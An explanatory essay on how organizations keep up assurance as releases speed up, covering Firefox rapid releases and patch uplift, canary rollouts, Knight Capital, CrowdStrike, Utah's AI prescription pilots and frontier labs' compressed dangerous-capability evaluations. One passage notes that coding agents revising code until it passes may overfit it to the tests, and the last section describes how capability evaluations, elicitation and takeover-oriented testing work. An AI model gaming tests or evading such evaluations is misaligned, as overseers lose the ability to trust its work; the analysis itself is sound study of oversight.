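All sorting assumes that something quick and easy to observe predicts the risk that a full evaluation would find. Suppose a bank has 1,000 models, of which 50 have a serious fault, and time to validate 200. If it picks them at random, it will find about 10 of the faults. If it ranks the models by an easily observed sign that puts 40 of the faulty ones in the top 200, it will find 40. If the sign doesn't predict faults, the bank will again find about 10, but it will also have a document listing the other 800 models as low-risk.

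For some devices, regulators can use a good sign of recall risk that doesn't require a trial, which is whether the device supports or sustains life. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes a group of high-risk devices, of which 31% did so. Among those, 23.3% had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, compared with 4.5% of the others. A regulator who gave extra scrutiny to that 31% would have covered about 14 of the 20 devices with Class I recalls, or 70%.

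Even when a high-risk tier predicts risk well, most failures can occur in the tiers below it. In data from Dubin and colleagues, 5.2% of devices with premarket approval, the higher-risk tier, had a Class I recall, compared with 0.8% of those with 510(k) clearance. But so many more devices had 510(k) clearance that they made up 216 of the 232 devices with such recalls.

Other signs are hard to assess. It may take a trial to find out whether a new surface on an implant matters, and then the manufacturer can't use the answer to decide whether to run the trial. Whoever assesses the sign may also want a particular answer. Monzo had to identify its own high-risk customers while trying to grow, and a manufacturer chooses which predicate device to cite.

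The direct way to test the premise is to fully evaluate a random sample of low-tier products. If the bank validates 60 of its 800 low-tier models and finds no faults, the upper bound on the share of faulty models is 3/60, or 5%, by the rule of three, so about 40 models could still be faulty. To lower the bound to 1%, the bank would have to validate about 300 models, or about 250 after adjusting for there being only 800. Either number is more than it has time to validate in total.

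## Short release cycles and urgent exceptions in software

A software team that releases every few weeks has to decide many times a year how much testing a release needs, usually with the same testers. A company that sells hip implants may bring out a new model only every few years, so it has more time to debate the question. Some of the best evidence on how frequent releases affect testing comes from Mozilla's web browser, Firefox.

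Until March 2011, Mozilla released a major version of Firefox about once a year. It then moved to one every six weeks, partly to compete with Google's Chrome. Because the same organization kept developing the same program, researchers could compare versions from before and after the change without accounting for differences between companies. But they could not rule out the effects of other changes at Mozilla, since there was no parallel Firefox project on the old schedule to compare against.

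### Releasing every six weeks, testing for twelve

Developers put new code into Nightly, a test channel with about 100,000 users. Every six weeks the code moved to a larger group, first Aurora, with about a million users, then Beta, with ten million, and finally everyone else. A new version came out every six weeks, but each had spent twelve weeks in Aurora and Beta, where developers mostly fixed faults instead of adding features. *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2014) puts the total time, including Nightly, at 18 weeks or more.

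Mozilla released new versions almost nine times as often as before, but each version still had months of testing because the versions overlapped. While one was in Beta, the next was in Aurora and a third was in Nightly.

Squarefree's *Rapid releases and crashes*, a blog post by a Firefox contributor, suggests that short cycles also made it easier to remove a change that was not working. Developers had less reason to rush in a half-finished change, because missing a release now meant waiting six weeks for the next one instead of a year.

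### Similar crash counts, faster fixes

Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, in *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, used the browser's automatic crash reports to compare Firefox 3.6 and 4 with Firefox 5 to 9, which followed a faster release schedule. After adjusting for how long each version was current, they found no significant difference in the number of bugs reported after release. The median number of crashes per day was also similar. But the versions on the faster schedule had usually been running for less time when they crashed. The researchers could not establish why, though in their 2014 study they suggested that developers were merging code between channels more often.

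These results are only mildly reassuring. With seven major versions in the sample, a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Crash counts are also a crude measure. Robert Kaiser, who monitored Firefox crashes daily, warned in a reply to the Squarefree post that crash counts depend on many other things, such as how widespread malware is.

The median time to fix a bug fell from 16 days to 6, but this may partly reflect which bugs developers fixed. The median covers only fixed bugs, and developers fixed a smaller share of the bugs found during testing. Suppose five easy bugs take 6 days each and five hard ones take 30. If developers fix all ten, the median is 18 days. If they fix only the easy ones, it is 6 days, even though nobody has worked faster. Khomh and colleagues found that harder bugs were moving to later releases. Bugs in the newer versions were also more recent, so the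 slowest fixes may be missing from the data.

A fix that is written quickly does not necessarily reach users quickly. It Will Never Work in Theory's *The Impact of Rapid Release Cycles on the Integration Delay* (2021) summarizes research on more than 70,000 Firefox issues. Mozilla had given priority to shipping fixes from the backlog, but after it moved to rapid releases it favored fixes made in the current cycle, so people who had already waited a long time waited even longer.

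Once release cycles are short, their exact length may matter little. In *Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?*, Jansen, Abou Khalil and colleagues (2021) studied 420 open-source projects with a median of ten days between releases. They found no significant link between cycle length and how many bugs developers fixed or how fast. This finding offers little evidence about moving from a yearly cycle to a six-week one, the shift that changed Firefox's testing most.

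### Fewer tests, run more often

*On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (Mäntylä, Khomh and colleagues, 2013) examined 312,502 runs of 1,547 Firefox tests. People ran about 90% of these tests by hand. In one, the tester visits two websites and checks that the Back and Forward buttons move between them.

| | Yearly releases | Six-week releases |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs per day (median) | 51 | 127 |
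| Different tests per major version | almost 1,100 for Firefox 4 | 270 for Firefox 5, 100 for Firefox 12 |
| Testers per day (median) | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Testers in total | 6,010 | 105 |
| Operating systems per version | 12 to 17 | 9 for most |

The total number of testers makes the decline look larger than it was, because the yearly releases cover almost five years of testing and the six-week releases cover little more than one. Mozilla still lost most of its volunteers, but it kept its core testing team and nearly doubled the number of contractors.

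A Mozilla test engineer told the researchers that the team had to "cut the fat" and concentrate on the areas most likely to fail. The engineer considered this narrow focus the new system's greatest strength and the loss of volunteers its greatest weakness. The volunteers' computers and habits had been more like those of the general public. Mozilla now often heard about problems only after release, "in effect turning our release early adopters into beta testers".

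Testing may have narrowed less than it appears. The data leave out most of Mozilla's automated tests, and the engineer said that Mozilla had automated its tests of Firefox in other languages. Testers also covered different operating systems in successive betas, and other Mozilla projects competed for volunteers. But Mäntylä and colleagues found fewer testers and fewer different tests even after adjusting for the time between releases and for trends over the years. The rise in test runs per day disappeared after the same adjustments, so the shorter intervals seem to explain it.

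In a longer version of the study, Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues found that successive releases under the new schedule had more tests and testers in common. Repeating the same tests is a good way to catch old faults that return, but faults the tests miss can survive release after release. The researchers also reviewed the wider literature and found little empirical evidence for the claimed advantages and disadvantages of rapid releases.

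Mozilla had to cut manual tests because running all of them for every release would take too much work. A six-week schedule produces almost nine releases a year, so running all 1,100 tests once per release would take about 9,500 test runs a year. At 100 tests per release, the total is about 870, which is less than one pass through the full set. Overlapping the versions gives testers more weeks on each one but doesn't increase the number of testers.

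### Patches that skip ahead

Another drawback of overlapping versions is that a fix entering Nightly takes at least twelve weeks to reach everyone, which is too long to leave a security hole open. An organization can make an urgent exception, letting a change skip normal checks because waiting seems worse. Mozilla does this through "patch uplift", in which a patch (a set of changes to the code) goes straight from Nightly to Aurora, Beta or the public release. The patch loses six weeks of testing for each channel it skips.

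*Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (Castelluccio, An and Khomh, 2017) examines 7,267 uplift requests made from September 2014 through August 2016. Of these, 4,368 were for Aurora, 2,614 for Beta and 285 for the public release. Release managers, who had not reviewed the code themselves, decided on each request. In interviews, three of them said they considered how much users would suffer if the patch waited, how large and complex it was, whether anyone had checked that it worked, and how soon the next release was due. They generally trusted a developer's assessment of the risk unless they had had a bad experience with that developer.

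Based on the paper's counts of requests and uplifted issues, managers approved about 91% of requests for Beta and 81% for the public release. For the public release, the median approval took about half an hour, while the median refusal took three days. Managers explained that they delayed a decision when a patch was complex and they were undecided. Quick approval is often right when a browser is crashing on millions of computers, but it leaves little time to reconsider a patch before it reaches all users.

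### Faults in urgent patches

Between 7.9% and 8.8% of uplifted patches introduced a new fault, depending on the channel. The researchers identified these patches by tracing later fixes back to the code they corrected. The true rate could be higher, because 29% of the Beta uplifts they sampled for closer study (132 of 459) were faulty, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. It also gives no fault rate for patches that went through every channel, so it can't show that skipping channels caused the faults.

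The clearest warning sign was patch size. In Beta, the median faulty patch had 141 lines and the median clean one had 32. A patch with four times as many lines has about four times as many chances to contain a mistake, so this difference does not mean that large patches are worse line for line. More surprisingly, faulty patches in Aurora and Beta tended to come from more experienced developers. The release managers guessed that these developers got the hardest jobs, and one said, "If you call in the big guns, then it's a warning sign". The researchers added that managers may overlook risks in the work of people they trust.

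In *An Empirical Study of Patch Uplift in Rapid Release Development Pipelines*, Castelluccio, An and Khomh (2019) found that 37.5% of the faulty Beta uplifts they examined caused worse problems than the ones they were supposed to fix. If 8.3% of Beta uplifts were faulty, about 3% of all Beta uplifts would have done more harm than good. If 29% were faulty, the share would be about 11%. None of the 17 faulty uplifts they examined in the public release caused a worse problem, but with so few cases, the true share could still be as high as one in six.

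The researchers judged that more testing might have caught 25% to 30% of the faults that reached users, because people other than the original reporter could reproduce them and they affected popular features or showed up in automatic reports. That is a reasonable defense of uplift, since users lose less when a patch skips another six weeks in Beta if testing there would have missed most of the faults anyway.

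### How exceptions become routine

Under Mozilla's *Patch uplifting rules*, a developer who requests an uplift has to explain how users will be affected if it is refused, whether automated tests cover the code, and why the risk is low, medium or high. Mozilla warns in the rules that 56% of performance-related changes caused new faults. But it also allows less urgent changes, such as a "ridealong", a fix that would not justify its own update but can be included in one that Mozilla is already making. Mozilla also considers uplifts of new features to meet "business needs", much as American bank regulators accept an unvalidated model for "an urgent business need".

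Castelluccio and colleagues cite research on 50 popular games, which found that games with rapid releases had a higher proportion of urgent updates. One might expect fewer such exceptions when the next release is never far away.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account of how an organization gets used to exceptions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing seven people, after hot gas escaped through a rocket joint that rubber rings should have sealed. Engineers had already seen damage to such rings on earlier flights. In Vaughan's account, they came to accept it through a repeated sequence:

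1. They found damage that the design did not allow for.
2. They officially recognized it as a possible danger.
3. They investigated and found reasons to think it tolerable, such as a second ring behind the first.
4. Managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again.
5. It returned safely, which seemed to confirm the decision. When more damage appeared, engineers compared it with what they had already accepted.

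Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance, and it can happen without anyone hiding evidence or breaking a rule. The last step has the same weakness as comparing each medical device with the one before it, because the standard moves a little every time. Safe flights were also weaker evidence than they seemed. Challenger was lost on the shuttle program's 25th flight, and by the rule of three, 24 flights without a disaster rule out only failure rates above about one in eight.

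A software team could drift in the same way, by approving requests that are each only slightly less urgent than the last. It might first use the urgent route for a security hole, then for a common crash, then for a rare one, and eventually for a feature that sales has promised a customer.

Managers need to track the share of all changes that take the urgent route, because the failure rate of urgent changes can stay the same while the standard for urgency slips. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a month and 8% of its urgent ones cause faults. If the urgent share rises from 5% to 20%, the number of faulty urgent changes rises from 4 a month to 16, but the failure rate stays at 8%. Managers also need to track the reasons developers give, the size of the patches and whether anyone later does the skipped checks. A rising share alone could mean that there are more real emergencies, but if the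 reasons are also becoming less serious, the standard is probably slipping.

In the Firefox data, about 15% of resolved issues involved an uplift, which is a lot for an exception. But most requests were for Aurora, where the rules were deliberately lenient, and the monthly number of uplifts did not rise over the two years. The researchers chose that period because the numbers were stable, so their data can't show how the practice grew.

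Vaughan's evidence, like the enforcement orders against Block and Coinbase, is a case history of a known failure. It shows convincingly how exceptions can become normal, but we can't use it to estimate how often they do or how often that ends badly.

### Code that nobody can read in time

AI coding tools put pressure on a different check, the review of each change by a colleague. If developers submit twice as many changes and the number of reviewers stays the same, either changes wait longer or reviewers spend half as much time on each one. As with Coinbase's alerts, no one can tell from the record which approvals were hasty. To detect haste, a team could compare review time per line and later faults per line before and after it adopts the tools.

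In July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner described a case where reading every line of code was not feasible. Sumner created Bun, a set of tools for running and testing JavaScript programs, and used AI to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and that much of the work used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, so this is a developer's account of a success with an employer's product.

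The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner ran 64 copies of Claude at once to rewrite 535,496 lines in about two days. Each change went through two adversarial reviews, meant to find reasons to reject it, before it was added to the code. Getting the new code to compile into a runnable program took roughly another 12 hours. The project took 11 days, most of which Sumner spent watching the agents' output for problems and adjusting their instructions.

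The result added more than a million lines. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 83 working weeks to read them. Judged by length, the best warning sign of a faulty patch in Firefox, this patch was extraordinarily risky. It was about 7,000 times as long as the median faulty patch in Beta.

Sumner relied instead on a test suite with a million assertions, according to a passage Willison (2026) quotes. An assertion is a single check, such as whether a command returns the right number. The tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could check the new program as easily as the old one. Willison calls this crucial because the agents could check their work against the required behavior and keep correcting it. Sumner had not expected the experiment to work and decided to adopt the new code only after a high proportion of the tests passed.

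The tests also gave Bun a fixed standard, since developers had written them for the old program and the new one had to meet the same standard however many times the agents revised it. Rust's compiler adds another check by rejecting many memory errors, one of the two main causes of faults in Firefox's uplifted patches. Programmers can bypass some of those protections, though.

The rule of three does not apply to these million assertions, because developers write tests for the situations they think of instead of sampling real use at random. The suite could miss a fault that appears only under heavy load, or a quirk of the old program that users depend on. Agents that revise code until it passes may also fit it too closely to the tests. Adversarial reviews help less if the reviewers are copies of the model that wrote the code, since they may overlook the same faults.

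Rewriting a program is also an unusually favorable case, because the old version shows what the new one should do. A team that uses AI to add a new feature has no earlier version of that feature to follow, and if the same AI writes the tests, one misunderstanding can affect both the feature and its tests.

### Which tests survive a faster schedule

Releasing more often improves assurance when tests take almost no effort to repeat. The team can run every test on every version, and each version contains fewer changes, so a failure has fewer possible causes. If a fault gets through, the team can correct it sooner, and a staged rollout can limit how many people encounter it. When each test takes a person's time, more frequent releases multiply the hours needed, and the team drops the tests that seem least likely to find a fault. Most of those decisions may be right, but the team will have trouble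 finding out which tests it should have kept.

A team can avoid some of this loss by taking more time over an occasional version. Mozilla did something similar for companies that did not want a new browser every six weeks. It supported Firefox 10 for 54 weeks, and that version had 34 testers, more than any other on the new schedule. Running automated tests on every release and a full manual evaluation on every ninth would take about as much human effort as the old yearly schedule. The versions in between would still get less manual testing, but none would be more than eight releases away from one that people had tested thoroughly.

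## Staged rollout and monitoring in use

Mozilla's Nightly, Aurora and Beta channels were a staged rollout, in which an organization releases a product to a small share of users first and widens the release if no harm appears. Early users tried the browser on their own and it reported crashes automatically, so Mozilla did not have to write a test for every website or kind of computer. Live use can replace some pre-release testing, but the first users bear the risk.

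### Canaries, switches and rollbacks

Test systems never quite match the real service, and no set of tests covers everything users do, so some faults get through. A canary release is one way to limit the damage. According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers, they apply a change to part of a service for a limited time, compare that part with the rest, called the control, and then decide whether to continue.

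In Google's example, a new version of a service fails 20% of the requests it receives. If it handles 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail because of it. That can look like a normal error rate, so engineers have to count errors separately for each version. They also need to compare the versions over the same hours, since people may use a service differently on Sunday and Monday.

Two tools help a team undo a release quickly. A feature switch turns part of a program on or off without installing a new version, so a team can install new code everywhere, turn it on for 1% of users, and turn it off again within seconds. Automatic rollback returns users to the previous version when the canary's error rate exceeds the control's by a set margin, without waiting for someone to notice the problem.

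A canary is still an evaluation, and it takes time. Google strongly advises running only one at a time, because overlapping canaries can distort each other's results. A team that follows this advice and releases 20 times a day can give each canary at most 72 minutes. If a fault takes two hours to cause errors, the new version will reach all users before the team sees any errors.

Evidence on how much canaries help comes mainly from companies that use them. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. CloudKitchens uses them for over 80% of its releases. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen expect companies to want such checks more as AI writes more of their code. A company's estimate of its own success is weak evidence, but a canary would plausibly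 limit the damage from a fault that quickly causes errors.

### Error budgets

A canary limits the harm from one release, while an error budget limits the total failure that a team will accept before it stops releasing. The team first sets a target for reliability, such as being available 99.9% of the time. The budget is the remaining 0.1%. Over 30 days it comes to

30 × 24 × 60 × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes.

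If the service fails for longer than that, the team stops releasing until the service's record over the past 30 days is back within the target. Suppose it fails for 30 minutes on March 1 and 20 minutes on March 20. The total is 50 minutes, so releases stop on March 20. They can resume on March 31, when the first failure leaves the 30-day window.

Canary releases make the error budget last longer. A version that fails 20% of requests would use up the whole 43.2 minutes in 3.6 hours if all users had it, but in three days if only 5% of them did.

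*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) halts all changes except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults. Thurgood attributes about 70% of outages to changes, so a halt removes the main cause of failure and gives developers time to improve reliability. The team also doesn't have to argue about whether the next release is risky, because the halt depends on failures that have already happened.

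Teams may not follow the rule strictly. Google Cloud (2018) concedes that a month-long freeze after one large outage "may not be acceptable", and recommends at least slowing releases drastically. In another of its scenarios, engineers pause new features only if they haven't found the cause after a week. These compromises are sensible, but if a team makes one every month, the error budget no longer limits its releases.

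The budget also covers only failures the team counts. If a website shows a customer someone else's bank statement, its monitoring may record a successful request.

### What a small first group can miss

Suppose a fault harms 1 in 100,000 users each day, and a company gives the new version to 100,000 people for one day. It should expect one case on average, but the chance of seeing none is

(1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%.

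If the company then releases the version to 100 million users, the fault will harm about 1,000 people a day. By the rule of three, the company would have needed to run the trial for three days to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

Adding stages helps considerably:

| Users, for one day | Expected cases | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 million | 10 | 0.005% |
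| 10 million | 100 | almost zero |

A company that misses the fault on the first day will almost certainly see cases on the second, by which time about 11 people have suffered harm.

That assumes someone recognizes the cases. Suppose that on an average day 5 in 100,000 users have the same trouble for other reasons. The first group would average six cases a day instead of five, which would not seem unusual. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, the company would have to watch 100,000 users for about six weeks, even if it knew the normal rate exactly.

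The first users may also differ from the rest. If they are all employees with new laptops, the company will not learn about a fault that affects only old laptops.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

On August 1, 2012, a faulty software release caused the American stockbroker Knight Capital to make millions of unwanted trades in about 45 minutes. The firm ultimately lost more than $460 million. The official account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

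The New York Stock Exchange was starting a program for small investors' orders that morning, and Knight had written new code to take part. The code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

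From July 27, Knight installed the new code in stages, on a few of its eight servers at a time, but a technician missed the eighth. When orders arrived on August 1 with the switch on, seven servers processed them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market. As a result, 212 customer orders led to about four million trades.

Knight therefore staged only the installation of its code. The exchange's program had not started, so installing the code a few days early could not show how it would handle real orders.

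The SEC identified other missing safeguards. Knight did not require a second technician to review the installation, a check the SEC thought could have prevented the event. Knight had no adequate control that compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it, and no procedure for halting the system when it behaved abnormally.

Before the market opened, Knight's software sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any control that could stop the orders.

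Knight's attempted rollback made things worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and Power Peg began running on those too. The old version had been safe only while nobody used the switch. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

### CrowdStrike's faster route

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that detects attacks on companies' computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating Falcon. New versions of the program go first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, and then to all customers, who can choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike also sends out Rapid Response Content, files that help Falcon recognize new kinds of attack. It checked these files automatically but did not release them in stages.

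On July 19, 2024, one of these files crashed more than eight million Windows devices before CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had existed since February. The file required Falcon to examine a 21st piece of information, but Falcon's code supplied only 20, and reading past the end of the list crashed Windows. The mismatch had gone undetected because CrowdStrike's tests and earlier files accepted any value in the 21st position, so Falcon never read it. The automatic check passed the new file because it was written on the assumption that Falcon would supply all 21.

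CrowdStrike had no test for this case and no check to stop Falcon from reading past the end of the list. It also released its other software in stages, but not these files. Computers crashed soon after receiving the file, so even a short first stage would probably have revealed the fault. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of computers first, about 80,000 might have crashed instead of eight million.

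The faster route existed because protection against a new attack is less useful if it arrives late. But this file was meant to collect data on possible new attack methods, which probably could have waited an hour. CrowdStrike had in effect assigned risk tiers by file type, treating configuration data as safer than code, although either could crash a computer. It also relied on the success of four earlier files, none of which had used the 21st position. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged rollout for these files and given customers more control over when they receive them.

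### Utah's AI prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. Physicians review its work in three stages, as reported by Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*:

- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
- Up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards.
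- After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes an AI that can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and does not treat severe acne. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. Sara Gerke, a law professor, asked whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review, which a state cannot waive.

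The first stage is large enough to reveal frequent mistakes. If Nolla's figure holds, the physician should disagree with no more than about four of the first 100 prescriptions, so 20 disagreements would be alarming. A milder problem could escape notice, because even if the true rate of disagreement were 8%, there would be about a 9% chance of seeing four or fewer disagreements in the first 100.

The first 500 patients are far too few to reliably detect rare harms. If none of them has a serious reaction, the upper bound on the true rate is 0.6%, or about 1 in 167. If the reaction affects 1 patient in 10,000, there is only a 5% chance of seeing a case among those 500. If the AI is changed after the 400th patient, Nolla will need to show that the earlier results still apply.

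The size of the weekly sample affects which errors it can detect. Suppose a physician checks 50 prescriptions a week. If 1% of all prescriptions contain a certain error, the physician has a 39% chance of finding an example in one week and an 87% chance within four. If only 1 in 1,000 contains it, the physician would have to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. That would take 60 weeks, which is longer than the year-long pilot. A physician who sees only the same photographs and answers as the AI may also make the same mistake.

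These limits seem acceptable for acne creams, mainly because the short list of treatments rules out the most dangerous prescriptions. They would matter much more if Nolla added stronger drugs.

Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, shows how a clean safety record can mislead. Healthesystems reports that a physician reviews renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to a pharmacy. After about three months, no one had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But the pilot was still in its first stage, so the record provided little evidence about how safe the AI would be without a licensed practitioner approving each renewal. The office said it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions.

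### Four conditions for staged rollout

The method rests on four conditions:

- harm appears soon
- someone can trace it to the release
- the number of people exposed limits the harm
- someone can reverse it

CrowdStrike's crashes appeared so quickly that a first stage of an hour would have been enough to catch them. Other products need far longer stages. For a system that processes long jobs, Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one job takes. A cream that irritates the skin will often do so within weeks, but some harms from prescribing appear more slowly. The Utah Medical Board (2026) warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on an unsuitable treatment for months or years. A year-long pilot could miss much of that harm.

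Harm is easiest to trace to a release when some users or machines did not receive it. The CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers that received it, while those that came online after its withdrawal were unaffected. Knight could have compared its faulty server with the seven that were working correctly, but its monitoring did not single out the faulty one. The account where the shares accumulated also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. In Utah, acne may get worse whatever the AI prescribes, so without similar patients whom a doctor treated in the usual way, it would be hard to tell whether the AI had done worse.

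Limiting the number of users limits the harm only if each user adds a small, separate amount. Acne prescriptions meet this condition because a bad one harms one patient. At Knight, however, the 212 orders led to an average of about 19,000 trades each. Those trades also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by over 10%. Knight needed an automatic limit on the total value of its trades, as well as a small first group. A small first group may also not limit the harm from a data leak, because one user of a faulty version could download every customer's records. Google leaves data leaks out of its canary calculation.

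Reversing a release is often much easier than reversing its effects. CrowdStrike withdrew its file in 78 minutes, but ten days passed before it could report that about 99% of installations of the affected type were back online. Knight could stop sending orders, but it still had to bear the losses on shares it had already bought or sold. Utah can end a pilot at any time, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah’s AI Sandbox*, and a patient can stop using a cream. But if the AI mistook a skin cancer for acne, stopping the cream would not make up for the months the cancer went untreated. For harm of that kind, patients may have to rely on compensation. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm.

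Rollback also needs testing before anyone has to use it. Knight's staff returned seven servers to an older version without knowing how that version would handle the new orders. After its failure, CrowdStrike included rollback tests in its list of improvements.

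## What frontier labs do when releases outrun evaluations

Before a frontier lab gives a model to anyone outside, even a few early customers, it has to judge whether the model is too dangerous to release. That judgment rests mainly on dangerous-capability evaluations, and labs now have to make it often. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a successor to a recent model within eleven weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1 and its successor on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17.

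Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks many requests about biology and cybersecurity. Mythos blocks fewer, and only approved organizations can get it. Evaluators who want to know what the model can do usually test Mythos.

### Four parts of an evaluation

Labs publish a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable and Mythos 5.1 describes how the company tests for help with biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a known weapon, and the CB-2 threshold if it could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new one.

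Automated tests are the quickest part of an evaluation. Once a lab has built one, it can repeat it on every version of a model with little effort. In two of these tests, the model plans how to acquire a pathogen. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on them, and Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable. On another test, made up of virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for experts. A harder test allows two hours for designing RNA sequences, and Anthropic compares the model's results with those of 57 skilled people.

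In expert red-teaming, specialists try to develop a catastrophic plan with the model's help and then rate how much it contributed. On Anthropic's scale, 0 means nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, and 4 means insights that few experts in the world could provide. Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it a 0. With three chemists, it is hard to tell whether the third used the model less skillfully or the other two rated it more generously.

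A human uplift study measures the model's help more directly by having two groups attempt the same task, only one of them with the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. As of July 2025, the institute listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

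Groups this small can reliably reveal only large effects. With nine people per group and the usual 5% significance level, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the model raises the average score by about 1.4 standard deviations, or 21 points if the standard deviation is 15. A model that added 10 points could be a serious concern, and the study would probably miss it. Larger groups would help, but the lab would have to recruit more people with the right background and pay for more grading, both of which take time beyond the two days of writing.

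Anthropic also ran a 16-hour exercise that paired five biologists with specialists in using AI. The teams had to devise a defense against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the work of general microbiologists from that of plant-disease specialists, and seven of nine participants thought they could not have finished without the model. Because every team had the model, the evidence for how much it helped is largely the participants' own opinion.

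The fourth part, elicitation, means drawing out everything a model can do, and it affects the other three. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may look incapable when it is only refusing, so Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version without that training. Testers also have to find good prompts and give the model suitable tools and enough computing time. This work has no natural end, because testers who stop after a week might miss a dangerous ability that a better prompt would have revealed in the second, and an attacker who gets hold of the model may have months to find it.

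### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had spent six months testing GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. Some testers of a later model, o3, had less than a week. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

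By July 2026, testers were complaining about more than one company. They told Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks, and that computing bills rose as the tests grew. These testers want more access, so their accounts are not neutral. Firmer evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests whether models could speed up or take over AI research and publishes a summary of what it had to work with.

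METR (2026) had ten business days each with Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The evaluation of Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for more everyday work, came out three weeks later. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) worked from an early version and recorded its observations on September 23, almost seven weeks before the release. The table also includes Mythos 5, from June.

| Model | METR's summary appeared | What Anthropic provided | METR's own tests |
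|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June 9 | Access to the model and a little information about its capabilities | 38 difficult software tasks and a more open-ended research task |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | Ten business days of access, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview | Three tasks |
| Opus 5.5 | September 22 | Ten business days of access | Five tasks |
| Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | Access to an early version, a questionnaire and an interview | Several, including a contest to train a small language model quickly |

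Ten business days is half the period that the European Union's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations, but it is short enough for METR to keep up with releases. METR avoids a backlog by limiting how much it examines each time. Its summary for Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, supplemented by its own tests. In two weeks and with three tasks, it would be hard to give that information the critical scrutiny that American regulators expect for bank models.

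Outside evaluators can also lose access they once had. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had tested Mythos 5, did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic had paused some outside cybersecurity tests after an incident during one of the institute's tests. The pause may have been reasonable, but it left one fewer independent group examining a model that Anthropic described as its strongest yet at cyber tasks.

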